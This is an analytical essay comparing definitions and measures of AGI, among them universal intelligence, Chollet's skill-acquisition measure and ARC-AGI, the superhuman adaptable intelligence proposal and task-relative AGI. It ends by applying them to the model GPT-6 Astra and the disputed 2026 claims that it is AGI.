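Two testers who measure perplexity using the same model, text and way of dividing the text into words should get the same number, even if they disagree on a definition of AGI. OpenAI calls perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ", and Pachocki published the company's own scores a week before the proposal.

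Perplexity doesn't measure how far a model exceeds people. If one model scores 6 and another 5, the second predicts text better, but the scores don't show whether either model is a better chemist than a person. Testers could ask people to predict the same text, but people rarely practise this and employers don't hire them for it. The laboratories would still have to find out how perplexity relates to the abilities they want to limit, and account for the harness and the number of copies running together, neither of which changes a model's perplexity.

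Altman and Brockman suggest that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That concern is sensible, but people's ability to monitor models is different from the models' skill at predicting text. Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories obeyed it or what would happen if one didn't. The education researcher Stephen Downes calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits (Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*). A limit that loosens over time could still restrain a laboratory in the meantime, but only if the laboratories agreed on a number and on someone to enforce it.

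## Definitions of intelligence that do not start from humans

OpenAI's proposed limit on superintelligence would need a scale that continues above the human level. A scale based on human success rates can't do this, because a problem that nobody can solve has no finite level on it. Some researchers have instead tried to define intelligence without mentioning people. Their definitions are more exact than the companies', but each depends on a decision about which tasks to count and how much weight to give them.

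### Universal intelligence

The most ambitious attempt came from Shane Legg, who had earlier suggested the name AGI, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they looked for what psychologists' definitions of intelligence had in common and concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program, an animal or a person. An environment is anything that responds to those actions, such as a maze or a chess opponent. After each action, the agent receives an observation and a reward, which is a number indicating how well it is doing. Legg and Hutter use rewards to represent goals because many agents can't understand instructions, which is also why people train dogs with treats.

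Their formula gives each agent a single score:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- μ is an environment.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards add up to no more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in μ.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes μ.

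The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit in its description. Legg and Hutter couldn't weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many. They favoured simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but an intelligent agent would predict 10.

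*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging agents by their decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason to give simpler environments more weight. The objection seems fair because, even if simple explanations are more likely to be true, simple environments may not be the ones in which people most need an agent to do well.

To see how the formula works, suppose that only three environments exist and that their descriptions are unrealistically short. One agent is a simple learner that repeats whatever has earned rewards, and the other is an excellent chess program that is bad at everything else.

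| What earns a reward | Shortest description | Weight | Learner's expected reward | Chess program's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing the left button | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Alternating between two buttons | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Winning at chess | 6 bits | 1/64 | 0 | 1 |

The learner scores 0.9/4 + 0.8/8 + 0/64, or 0.325. The chess program scores 0.2/4 + 0.2/8 + 1/64, or about 0.091. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a basic program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well. They don't know how high a person would score. Much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses, so they think some learning programs might score nearly as high.

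The weights heavily favour simple environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments need descriptions of more than 100 bits, yet those with shorter descriptions almost completely determine an agent's score. A hundred bits is about a dozen typed characters. Describing a hospital would take far more, so an agent's performance there would add almost nothing to its score.

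### Why the score can't be calculated, and why rankings can change

Nobody can calculate universal intelligence exactly. To find K(μ), a researcher would have to check whether any shorter program also describes the environment. Some of those programs would run forever, and no general method can determine which ones.

Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a practical test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern, though nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern. If they defined it as a sequence that passes a fixed set of tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating an agent's score by testing it in a sample of randomly generated environments. Legg and Veness (2011) later worked on such an estimate in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

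Another problem is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in, which a better approximation would not change. Legg and Hutter measure length on a "reference machine", an idealised computer with its own programming language. Suppose its designer builds in the rules of chess, so that describing chess takes only one bit while the two button games take five and six. The weights become 1/2 for chess and 1/32 and 1/64 for the button games. The learner's score falls to 0.041 and the chess program's rises to 0.509, which reverses their ranking even though neither agent has changed.

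Legg and Hutter knew about this problem but expected it to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the reference machine was simple. Changing the machine alters the length of a description by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two machines. But a difference of 100 bits would change an environment's weight by a factor of about 10³⁰.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how badly the choice of reference machine can distort an agent's score. In one example, 99.9% of the weight goes to an environment where the agent's first action determines whether it earns the maximum reward forever or nothing. An agent that happens to start with the right action scores above 0.999, and one that starts with the wrong action scores below 0.001, however well either does in other environments. With a suitable machine,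 even an agent that does nothing can come arbitrarily close to the top score.

No sensible researcher would choose these machines, and Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural, but nobody has found a rule that picks out a natural one. Researchers could require the machine to be easy to translate into some standard machine, but then they would have to choose the standard. Hutter himself changed his description of universal intelligence, which he and Legg wrote in 2007 "does not depend on any subjective criteria" and which he and Leike called "entirely subjective" in 2015.

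### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, also wanted a mathematical definition, but one that took account of how a system had acquired its skills. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that developers can give a system skill at almost any task by building in knowledge of the task or providing enormous amounts of training data. He gives the example of a program that stores a huge number of situations from a video game, with a good response to each. In a new situation, it uses the response to the most similar stored one. With enough data, it could master the game while having almost no ability to learn anything else.

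OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, beat top human players after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, players who weren't champions found reliable ways to win. The system handled only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Like Deep Blue's skill at chess, its skill at Dota 2 was weak evidence of other abilities.

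Chollet therefore defines a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The scope is the range of tasks under consideration. In simplified form, a system's result on one task is:

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Chollet measures the last three quantities against the amount of information in the shortest program that does the task well enough:

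- Priors are the share of that information the system has before it starts training.
- Experience is the relevant, new information the system receives during training. If a slow learner fails to absorb something, it counts again when the system sees it again.
- Generalisation difficulty is the share that the system can't get from its starting knowledge or from the simplest program that fits its training examples.

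A system's overall intelligence is its average result across the scope, with more weight on tasks that people value more.

Suppose three systems reach the same skill, which counts as 1, on a task whose shortest program is 100 bits long. The first starts with 20 of those bits and gets 30 from its training. The remaining 50 give a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, so its result is 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3), or 1. The second starts with the same knowledge but has to be trained on the same examples repeatedly, which raises its experience to 0.8 and halves its result to 0.5. The developers of the third build in 95 of the 100 bits. At most five bits are left to work out, so its result can't be much above 0.05.

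Universal intelligence doesn't penalise built-in knowledge in this way. As Leike and Hutter point out, an agent could score well by memorising what an ideal agent would do over a long enough period. Chollet's measure would give that agent a low score because it would have learned almost nothing itself. But his measure is no easier to calculate, since it also depends on finding the shortest possible programs.

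*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is the whole of intelligence. An experienced doctor who recognises a rare disease at once may not be learning anything, yet most people would call the diagnosis intelligent. Chollet would call it a skill that the doctor's intelligence had produced. He offers his definition as a guide for research and doesn't claim that it is the only correct one.

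### What the three versions of ARC-AGI ask for

Chollet published the first ARC-AGI test alongside his definition. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, a diagonal line grows until it hits a red obstacle and bounces off. The test-taker has three attempts to get the size of the answer grid and every square in it right. Chollet kept 200 of the 1,000 puzzles private so that developers couldn't prepare for them.

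The second version keeps the grids but requires longer chains of reasoning. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) explains that each step depends on the result of the previous one, so the answer is almost impossible to predict without working through every step.

The third version replaces puzzles with games. A player sees a 64-by-64 grid and has to discover what each action does, what the goal is and how to reach it. *Schema* (2026) reports 25 public games, with 183 levels in total, and 110 that are not public. Later levels are harder and combine rules from earlier ones.

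*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the scoring, which counts every action a player takes, whether to explore the game or to carry out a plan. A system's score on a completed level is:

(human baseline's actions ÷ system's actions)², up to a maximum of 115%

If the human baseline for a level is 20 actions, a system scores 100% for finishing it in 20 actions, 25% for finishing it in 40, and zero for not finishing it. Later levels count for more. *VISTA* (2026) notes that a system's score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels it completes. Finishing the easy levels quickly therefore can't make up for failing the hard ones.

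The third version is closer to Chollet's definition than the first, which gave no credit for learning a rule efficiently. But it measures only the experience a system gains during the game, not what the system learned beforehand, which Chollet's formula would include under priors. He also advised against using such a test for systems with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes. Models trained on much of the internet are arguably such systems.

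### Where humans come back in

Chollet limited the knowledge required for his puzzles to four kinds that people seem to have from birth. People expect objects to hold together and persist, and they expect some things to act with a purpose. They can also compare and add small numbers, and they understand basic shapes and distances. Relying only on this knowledge makes the comparison with people fairer, but it also ties the test to how humans understand the world. A machine that sensed the world through radio signals might learn quickly and still have trouble seeing a group of coloured squares as an object.

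*DiG-bench* (2026) offers some evidence that the visual format matters. It presents text versions of five public ARC-AGI-3 games, with short strings of characters in place of the grids. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro took an average of 29 steps per level in these versions, compared with 47 for people, although people had been more efficient in the original games. The sample is small, and the paper calls the comparison crude. But if the result holds more widely, part of the human advantage came from a format that suits human vision.

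The choice of puzzles depends on people too. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) states that every version of the test should be "easy for humans, hard for AI". In the first version, at least one of three people with high IQs had solved each puzzle. Tasks that AI can learn and people can't would never meet these conditions, so the test can't show what people lack. A low score on a new version does show that AI still lacks something people have.

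The human baseline also limits what a high score can show. A system gets the maximum score for a level once it takes about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, so one that takes 90% fewer scores no higher. The best models now beat the baseline on most levels, so the test can't measure how far they exceed people.

Chollet accepts the human standard, calling it "not only legitimate" but necessary. He argues that measuring intelligence requires choosing a range of tasks, and that human tasks are the only range researchers can meaningfully assess at present. This is a good reason to start with human tasks, but it weakens as AI takes on work that no person can do.

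### The argument that humans are specialists

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, want to abandon both the human standard and the word "general". One of the four authors is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Evolution fitted people to the tasks that mattered for their survival, so human intelligence is specialised.
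2. A definition that treats human intelligence as general therefore contradicts itself.
3. People are very useful despite being specialised, so AI doesn't have to be general to be useful.
4. A system with limited resources can do better at a task by concentrating on it.
5. Researchers should therefore aim for AI that can quickly learn to exceed people at any task they can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do.

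They call this goal superhuman adaptable intelligence.

Their first premise draws on Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers have trouble with tasks people find easy, such as walking, but do well at ones people find hard, such as chess. Walking feels easy because evolution equipped people for it. How hard a task feels to people is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine.

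Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards. They say it isn't particularly difficult to write a program that plays much better than he does, and he would lose to the best computers.

The chess example shows that "good at chess" needs a reference group, but it concerns performance rather than generality. Chollet's route-finding example is more relevant to generality. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map. When asked for the longest route instead, they do worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest point. The two problems look similar, but people's ability at the first doesn't carry over well to the second.

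### Whether brains can learn anything

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis called brains "extremely general". According to Goldfeder and colleagues, the two men hold that a brain is general in the same sense as a computer, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

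Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people never have enough time, memory or attention. A person with a pencil and plenty of paper could in principle follow Deep Blue's instructions, but doing so would take several lifetimes, so it hardly counts as an ability. At one chess position a second, examining the 200 million positions that Deep Blue examined each second would take more than six years.

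They add that people can represent only a tiny fraction of all possible functions, or rules that turn inputs into outputs. For example, a rule might give a yes or no for every possible set of answers to 60 yes-or-no questions. If the rule has no pattern, storing it takes 2⁶⁰ bits, more than a billion billion, so nobody could learn most rules of this kind.

But the same argument applies to machines, because no computer of a realistic size could learn most of them either. If this makes people specialised, then every machine anyone could build is specialised too, and the word "general" no longer distinguishes any of them from the rest. The best reply to this argument, and to Alison Gopnik's claim that there is no such thing as general intelligence, is that generality need not be perfect.

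Hassabis and Goldfeder and colleagues disagree partly because Hassabis is asking what a brain could learn without practical limits, while Goldfeder and colleagues are asking what it can learn within them. Chollet's position is more useful than either because he treats generality as a matter of degree. He compares the human mind to the human body, which evolved for running on the African savanna but can also climb Everest and swim across lakes. That range is impressive, but the body would die at once in most of the universe.

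### Three tests for a definition

Goldfeder and colleagues propose that a definition of the field's goal should be feasible, internally consistent and assessable. This means that a system could achieve the goal in theory, that the definition doesn't call something general if it isn't, and that researchers have a clear way to measure progress. They think none of the main existing definitions meets all three criteria.

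| Definition | Fault they find | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Not feasible | No system with finite resources can do well in every computable environment |
| DeepMind's levels | Not feasible | No such system can perform well enough on so many tasks |
| The AGI score | Not consistent | Human thinking isn't general |
| Chollet's definition | Not consistent | Chollet himself says human thinking is general only in a limited sense |
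| OpenAI's charter | Not consistent or assessable | It covers only paid work, and the list of tasks to test keeps growing |

Some of these verdicts are too harsh. DeepMind's levels require a wide range of non-physical tasks, which is a tiny part of everything computable. Universal intelligence is a scale, which can be useful even if nothing reaches the top. The charges of inconsistency mostly depend on the strict meaning of "general". Goldfeder and colleagues reply that loose wording matters when it names the goal of a field, because it can lead researchers to think that AI should imitate people. This argument supports changing the name more than it supports rejecting the definitions.

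Their own definition has trouble with the third test. They would measure superhuman adaptable intelligence by how fast a system learns new tasks, but "any task humans can do" is as open-ended as the list they object to in OpenAI's charter. They also don't specify how to measure speed. A system that completes a thousand years of simulated practice in an afternoon learns quickly in elapsed time but slowly by Chollet's measure of experience.

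The definition still depends on human judgement because it requires tasks outside the human range to have "utility". Without this requirement, it would include endless pointless tasks, such as memorising random numbers. Goldfeder and colleagues do not define "utility", though they mention economic value and agreement within society as possible standards. Both depend on what people want, and economic value would bring back many of the problems with OpenAI's charter.

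This isn't necessarily a fault, because letting people decide which tasks matter is different from using human performance as the pass mark. However, the definition of superhuman adaptable intelligence does both, since a system must also exceed people at every task they can do. Two testers who agreed on all the measurements could still disagree about whether a system qualified if they had different ideas of what is useful.

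### What the no-free-lunch theorem shows

Goldfeder and colleagues base much of their case against generality on the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It shows that any two optimisation methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems. Similar results hold for learning.

For example, suppose two programs see the first two digits of a three-digit sequence of 0s and 1s and predict the third. One predicts that it will be the same as the second digit, and the other predicts that it will be different. Each program is right about four of the eight possible sequences, so neither is better on average. But if the digits record whether it is light or dark outside at one-minute intervals, nearly every digit is the same as the one before, and the first program is almost always right.

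The theorem shows that no method can learn well without some assumption about the problems it will meet. It therefore rules out a learner that is better than all others on every possible problem. It doesn't rule out a broad learner in the actual world, where problems share a lot of structure. Chollet himself notes that the tasks that matter in our universe are nothing like an equal mixture of all possible problems. Legg and Hutter's formula also weights environments unequally, giving more weight to simple ones.

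Goldfeder and colleagues also put the argument in terms of energy. If a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost none. But this assumes that learning one task doesn't help with others. A child who learns to read can use that skill to study history, cookery and law. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share a structure, and can hurt when they conflict. So researchers have to test whether a specialist beats a generalist at a particular task. The best evidence Goldfeder and colleagues offer is the success of specialised systems such as AlphaFold.

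### Generality relative to a set of tasks

Because every learner depends on assumptions, *The Relativity of AGI* defines AGI as a relation between a system and four other things: a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, a measure of performance, and a budget of resources such as time and memory. To qualify, a system must satisfy nine conditions, including breadth, the ability to adapt, and useful transfer from earlier tasks to new ones.

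The same system can therefore be AGI for one mixture of tasks and not for another. Suppose the breadth condition requires success on 95% of tasks, and an assistant can do everything except repair boilers. The assistant passes if boiler repairs make up 1% of the tasks but fails if they make up 6%. Leike and Hutter's result about reference machines is similar, since changing the machine also changes how much each task counts.

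*The Relativity of AGI* also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the mixture can stop a system from being AGI. Its proof doesn't support this in general, because the change has to be larger than the failure rate that the breadth condition allows. In the example, a system that succeeded on every task in the original mixture would still pass after a change of 1%. Only a system already close to the pass mark could fail after an arbitrarily small change.

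The paper claims that no computable procedure can always determine correctly whether a system is AGI. The proof relies on Rice's theorem, which concerns properties of what programs do, such as whether they ever print a particular word. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no computable procedure can correctly determine whether each program has it.

The proof assumes that some systems are AGI by the paper's definition and others aren't, which is reasonable. But Rice's theorem applies to the class of all programs, including those that never stop, while the systems in the paper have limited time and memory. If the family of tasks is also finite, a tester could in principle run any system on every task within those limits and record the results. The theorem doesn't automatically apply to these systems, and the paper gives no separate argument that it does.

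Even if the result held, it would rule out only a procedure that is never wrong about any system. Testers can usually accept a small chance of error. If they tried a system on 10,000 tasks drawn at random, their estimate of its success rate would be within about one percentage point of the true figure 95% of the time. But they would first have to agree on the mixture of tasks to draw from.

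## One AI system judged by rival definitions

GPT-6 Astra is a useful case for comparing these definitions, because OpenAI and others have published many of its results and well-informed people still disagree about whether it is AGI. Some of the definitions give a fairly clear answer, while others depend on evidence that nobody has yet published.

### What Brockman and Huang claimed

Brockman was cautious about calling Astra AGI when OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026. If people later asked when AGI was created, he told reporters, "I think it might be about this model", as Fried reports. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that he also said "I think we're there", but left readers to decide for themselves. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he described AGI as a "mission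 concept or spiritual concept", as Siegler records. He was even less definite in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement, where he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold".

Huang was blunter, writing on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that the same post credited more than 100,000 Nvidia chips with training Astra and promised 400,000 more. Nvidia sells those chips and had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February, so Huang had a financial reason to make the claim, though that doesn't make it false. According to 吴, Huang had already said on a podcast in March 2026 that he thought AGI had been achieved, so Astra can't be what convinced him.

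Neither man named a test that Astra had passed. The Next Web links Brockman's claim to OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans", which is too vague to test. In 2024 Huang had at least suggested a standard, passing almost every exam written for humans, but he didn't repeat it in September.

### Astra's results and their conditions

| Test | What the model has to do | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
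| ARC-AGI-3 | Work out unfamiliar games | 62.7% | Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep |
| ARC-AGI-3 | The same games | 99.9% | A harness that keeps the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve very hard mathematics problems | 97.6% | Second version of the problem set |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer | 72.6% | Only tasks that work without internet access, with partial credit |
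| Agents' Last Exam | Do complex professional tasks | 59.3% | Best result at any effort setting |
| AutomationBench | Carry out office procedures | 41.4% | Best result at any effort setting |

The ARC-AGI-3 scores come from ARC Prize. The others come from OpenAI, which reports Astra's best result on each test at any reasoning-effort setting, so the scores don't all describe the same set-up. The two best-known ARC-AGI-3 results also come from different settings. Astra scored 99.9% at "high" effort, but it used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels at "max" effort, where it scored 98.6%. At "max" effort, it used on average about half as many actions per level as people did.

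ARC Prize tested Astra at six effort settings in each harness. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% in the one that keeps the model's reasoning. This suggests that Astra could work out the games at any setting but often lost track of what it had learned when it had to rely on its own notes.

The test deducts points for wasted actions as well as unfinished levels, so Astra's score of 62.7% doesn't mean that it failed to finish 37% of the levels. A player who finished every level but took about 26% more actions than the human baseline would get the same score.

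When ARC Prize launched the test, it warned that saturating it (scoring so high that little room for improvement remains) would not prove AGI, and it repeated that warning about Astra. But its tone had changed. Earlier in 2026, *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, in which ARC Prize published its data on human players, stated, "We do not yet have AGI." In September, ARC Prize said only that it was not claiming Astra was AGI. The Next Web reports that ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop thought the evidence was not yet sufficient.

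吴 argues that Astra does very well when a task has clear rules and a checkable answer, but often fails when the procedure is long and the goal is vague. The scores fit this explanation but don't establish it, because the tests also differ in difficulty. OpenAI's results table compares Astra with other models and gives no human scores. Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench would be better than human if experienced office workers would get 35%, but far worse if they would get 95%.

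Astra also wasn't the best model at everything. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, it scored 57.2% with tools, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. By November, models from Google and Anthropic had passed 97% on ARC-AGI-3, so anyone who calls Astra AGI because of its score on that test should probably say the same of them. When it came to work, even the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its employees.

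### Six definitions applied to Astra

| Definition | Verdict | Evidence used | Evidence missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Undetermined, but probably not met | Agents' Last Exam, AutomationBench and Epoch AI's tests on its own work | Comparisons with people across most occupations, including manual ones |
| DeepMind's levels | At least Emerging AGI; Competent AGI is undetermined | Scores in mathematics, coding and ARC-AGI-3 | Comparisons with skilled adults on an agreed list of tasks |
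| The AGI score | Undetermined | ARC-AGI-3 and Astra's note-taking | Grades in all ten domains, especially long-term memory |
| DeepMind's ten faculties | Undetermined | ARC-AGI-3's human baseline, which is relevant to learning and problem solving | A percentile for each faculty, and a threshold for AGI |
| ARC Prize's skill acquisition | Undetermined, though Astra beat the human baseline in one harness | ARC-AGI-3 in both harnesses | Tests of many other skills, including open-ended ones |
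| Amodei's powerful AI | Probably not met | FrontierMath, a result on prime numbers and Epoch AI's tests | Comparisons with the best people in most fields |

OpenAI could have made the first verdict easier to reach by reporting Astra's GDPval score. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* also cites the absence of one of the company's economic tests as a reason to question how much Astra proves about AGI. The most relevant remaining evidence is Astra's performance on Epoch AI's own work, which counts against Astra. But Epoch is a single research group whose work isn't typical of the economy.

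DeepMind's levels are difficult to apply to Astra because it is hard to find the right people to compare it with. Astra is probably well above the median skilled adult in mathematics and coding. But Competent AGI requires a system to reach that median on most non-physical tasks, and nobody has published percentiles for Astra across such a range.

Astra's most celebrated result, on ARC-AGI-3, would make little difference to its AGI score. GPT-5 scored 57, including 7 of the 10 points for on-the-spot reasoning. If a grader gave Astra all 10 because of that result, and nothing else had changed since GPT-5, Astra's total would be only 60. Long-term memory storage matters much more, because GPT-5 scored zero out of 10 on it.

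Whether Astra deserves any of those points depends partly on the harness. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, Astra can keep notes when a session becomes too long for the model to handle at once, and can search the earlier parts. Hendrycks and colleagues might call this a "contortion" that hides a missing ability. Brockman told Stratechery that he regards the storage method as a detail, as long as the system can learn and adapt to a person's needs. Two graders might therefore agree on everything Astra can remember and still give it different scores.

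Astra has the strongest claim to being AGI under the definition based on skill acquisition. It learned new games with fewer actions than people needed, and ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep separating people from AI. But ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. ARC Prize's definition also covers *any* skill a human can acquire, including skills the games don't test, such as calming a frightened child or running a restaurant.

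Astra comes closest to powerful AI in mathematics, where it helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart. The best previous result was 240. Amodei's definition requires similar brilliance in most relevant fields, and more skill at using a computer than the most capable humans have. Astra didn't meet the standards of an ordinary research group, as a system that good presumably would have.

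### The AGI Society's comparison and a bet with ten tasks

The AGI Society, which represents researchers in the field that Goertzel helped to found, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. A week after the launch, it published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), which compares Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. These include the Turing test, Nilsson's employment test and the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something that its designers can't explain by how they built it. For the Turing and Lovelace tests, the society had to cite evidence from earlier GPT models. It found that Astra's scores were relevant to several proposed parts of general intelligence, but that nobody had directly tested Astra on others. It also concluded that no test for AGI is generally accepted.

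One unusually specific proposal in the comparison comes from a bet that Gary Marcus made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they explain that they agreed to treat success at eight of ten tasks as strong evidence of generality.

| Standard | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and explain its plot; do the same for a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within hours |
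| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description |
| The most proficient people | Write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize; write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar; make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize; turn proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check |

A panel of judges will decide the bet after the end of 2027. If AI succeeds, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity, and if it fails, Brundage will give $20,000. Brundage therefore breaks even on average only if the chance of success is at least 91%.

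Astra's public results are relevant to some of these tasks, but they aren't enough to judge it on eight of them. Its ARC-AGI-3 results show that it can learn simple grid games, which is a weaker ability than learning almost any video game. Astra has also turned a difficult mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check, but a later clarification of that task suggests testing a system on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and requiring success on all of them.

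Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks require something closer to superintelligence. The objection has some force, because even a system that did all six of the easier tasks would need two of the four hardest to reach eight, and very few people could manage that. But Marcus and Brundage described success as strong evidence of generality and did not say it was required, so a system that failed might still be AGI under a lower standard.

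Forrester, a consultancy, also accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he helped develop the AGI score but turned to the ten tasks when Huang made his announcement. This charge is unconvincing because Marcus had agreed to the ten tasks about 20 months before Astra came out, and before he and his co-authors published the AGI score. Moreover, no one has shown that Astra meets either standard.

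### Whether several systems can count as one

Within days of the claims about Astra, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. An internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra then translated it into a form that a computer could check and verified it. The AGI Society argues that when one system demonstrates an ability, another system doesn't necessarily have it. Astra's part in the work is evidence that it can check advanced mathematics, but not that it could have found the proof.

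This matters because a company with several specialised systems can easily look as if it has a general one. A hospital can treat both a broken leg and a brain tumour, even if no doctor there can treat both. Patients may not care, because reception sends them to the right doctor. But a village hiring only one doctor needs to know what that doctor can do alone.

By the same reasoning, several models could count as one system if a user could give them any task and the software chose the right model without help. Testers would have to assess the whole system, including how often it chose badly and whether one model could use what another had learned. OpenAI's stronger model doesn't count as part of Astra on this basis, because a user who asks Astra a question can't rely on the stronger model to answer it.

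The definitions treat such collections differently. OpenAI's charter seems to allow them. Marcus and Brundage don't allow ten completely separate systems, but they do allow roughly $1 million in computing and ten weeks of one person's work to tailor a system to each task, or about $10 million and 100 weeks for all ten. This is generous, although people also need training before they can write a legal brief or a screenplay.

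### Disagreements about facts and disagreements about definitions

People who disagree about whether Astra is AGI may be disagreeing about what it can do or about what AGI means. If they would still disagree after seeing a complete and accurate record of what it can and can't do, their dispute is about the definition.

Some people think AGI arrived years before Astra. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in a 2023 essay that it had, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues also argued in 2026 that AGI already existed. Musser explains that Agüera y Arcas considers language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning a machine that masters it gains much broader abilities. Musser points out that this isn't true of people, who can lose language through brain damage and still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that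 language models have no such clean separation between language and reasoning.

That exchange is about facts, and experiments on language models could help settle it. But the dispute about the date is mostly about the definition, because Agüera y Arcas requires breadth and most of his opponents also require skill.

Forrester makes the most explicit case that AGI has arrived. In August 2025 it defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning skills, collaborating and building tools. It thinks Astra clearly builds tools but only just qualifies on learning, since what it learned in ARC-AGI-3 disappeared when the run ended. Collaboration is the weakest of the three. Forrester describes the first of its four stages as working within a specific domain under close supervision, which is an odd description of general intelligence. DeepMind's researchers might well call such a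 system narrow without disputing any of Forrester's observations about Astra, so this disagreement is also about the definition. Nobody can tell whether the same is true in Huang's case, because he gave no definition to compare with the facts.

Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks AGI has not arrived and objects to how AI models learn. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would read far less than people do and learn much better from it. Nobody at OpenAI would deny that its models need enormous amounts of text. But Bach requires efficient learning, as Chollet does, and he counts everything a model read before the test began.

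Goertzel's objection is harder to classify. He has used Astra and finds that it lacks a creative spark and does nothing he couldn't do himself, though it works faster. Whether Astra can be creative is partly a question of fact, and its work on prime numbers is some evidence that it can. But the definition Goertzel published in 2007 doesn't mention creativity. Most definitions also wouldn't disqualify a machine for being no better than Goertzel, and a machine that could do *everything* he can would satisfy many of them.

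*Do we already have AGI?*, by the writer Benjamin Todd, relies much more on facts. Writing before Astra existed, Todd surveyed the best-known definitions and concluded that models met none of them, because they were still worse than almost everyone at some mental tasks. His examples included simple web navigation, projects lasting more than a couple of days and learning from experience over more than about a week. Some of these examples are now out of date, because models including Astra can finish software tasks that take a person about a working week, and Astra is much better at using a computer. But Todd also mentioned organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom, and success at software is weak evidence that a model could do that. New results could change his verdict even if his definitions stayed the same.

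Todd also resists the label because he worries that calling today's models AGI will lead people to conclude that AGI isn't very important and leave them unprepared for systems that can do nearly everything people can. This is a sensible argument about how to use the word, but it has no bearing on what Astra can do.

Marcus disputes both the evidence and Huang's use of the term. Forrester reports his complaint that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus also doubts that Astra will cope with open-ended tasks in the real world. Results on such tasks could prove him wrong, and in his bet he specified in advance what would count as strong evidence.

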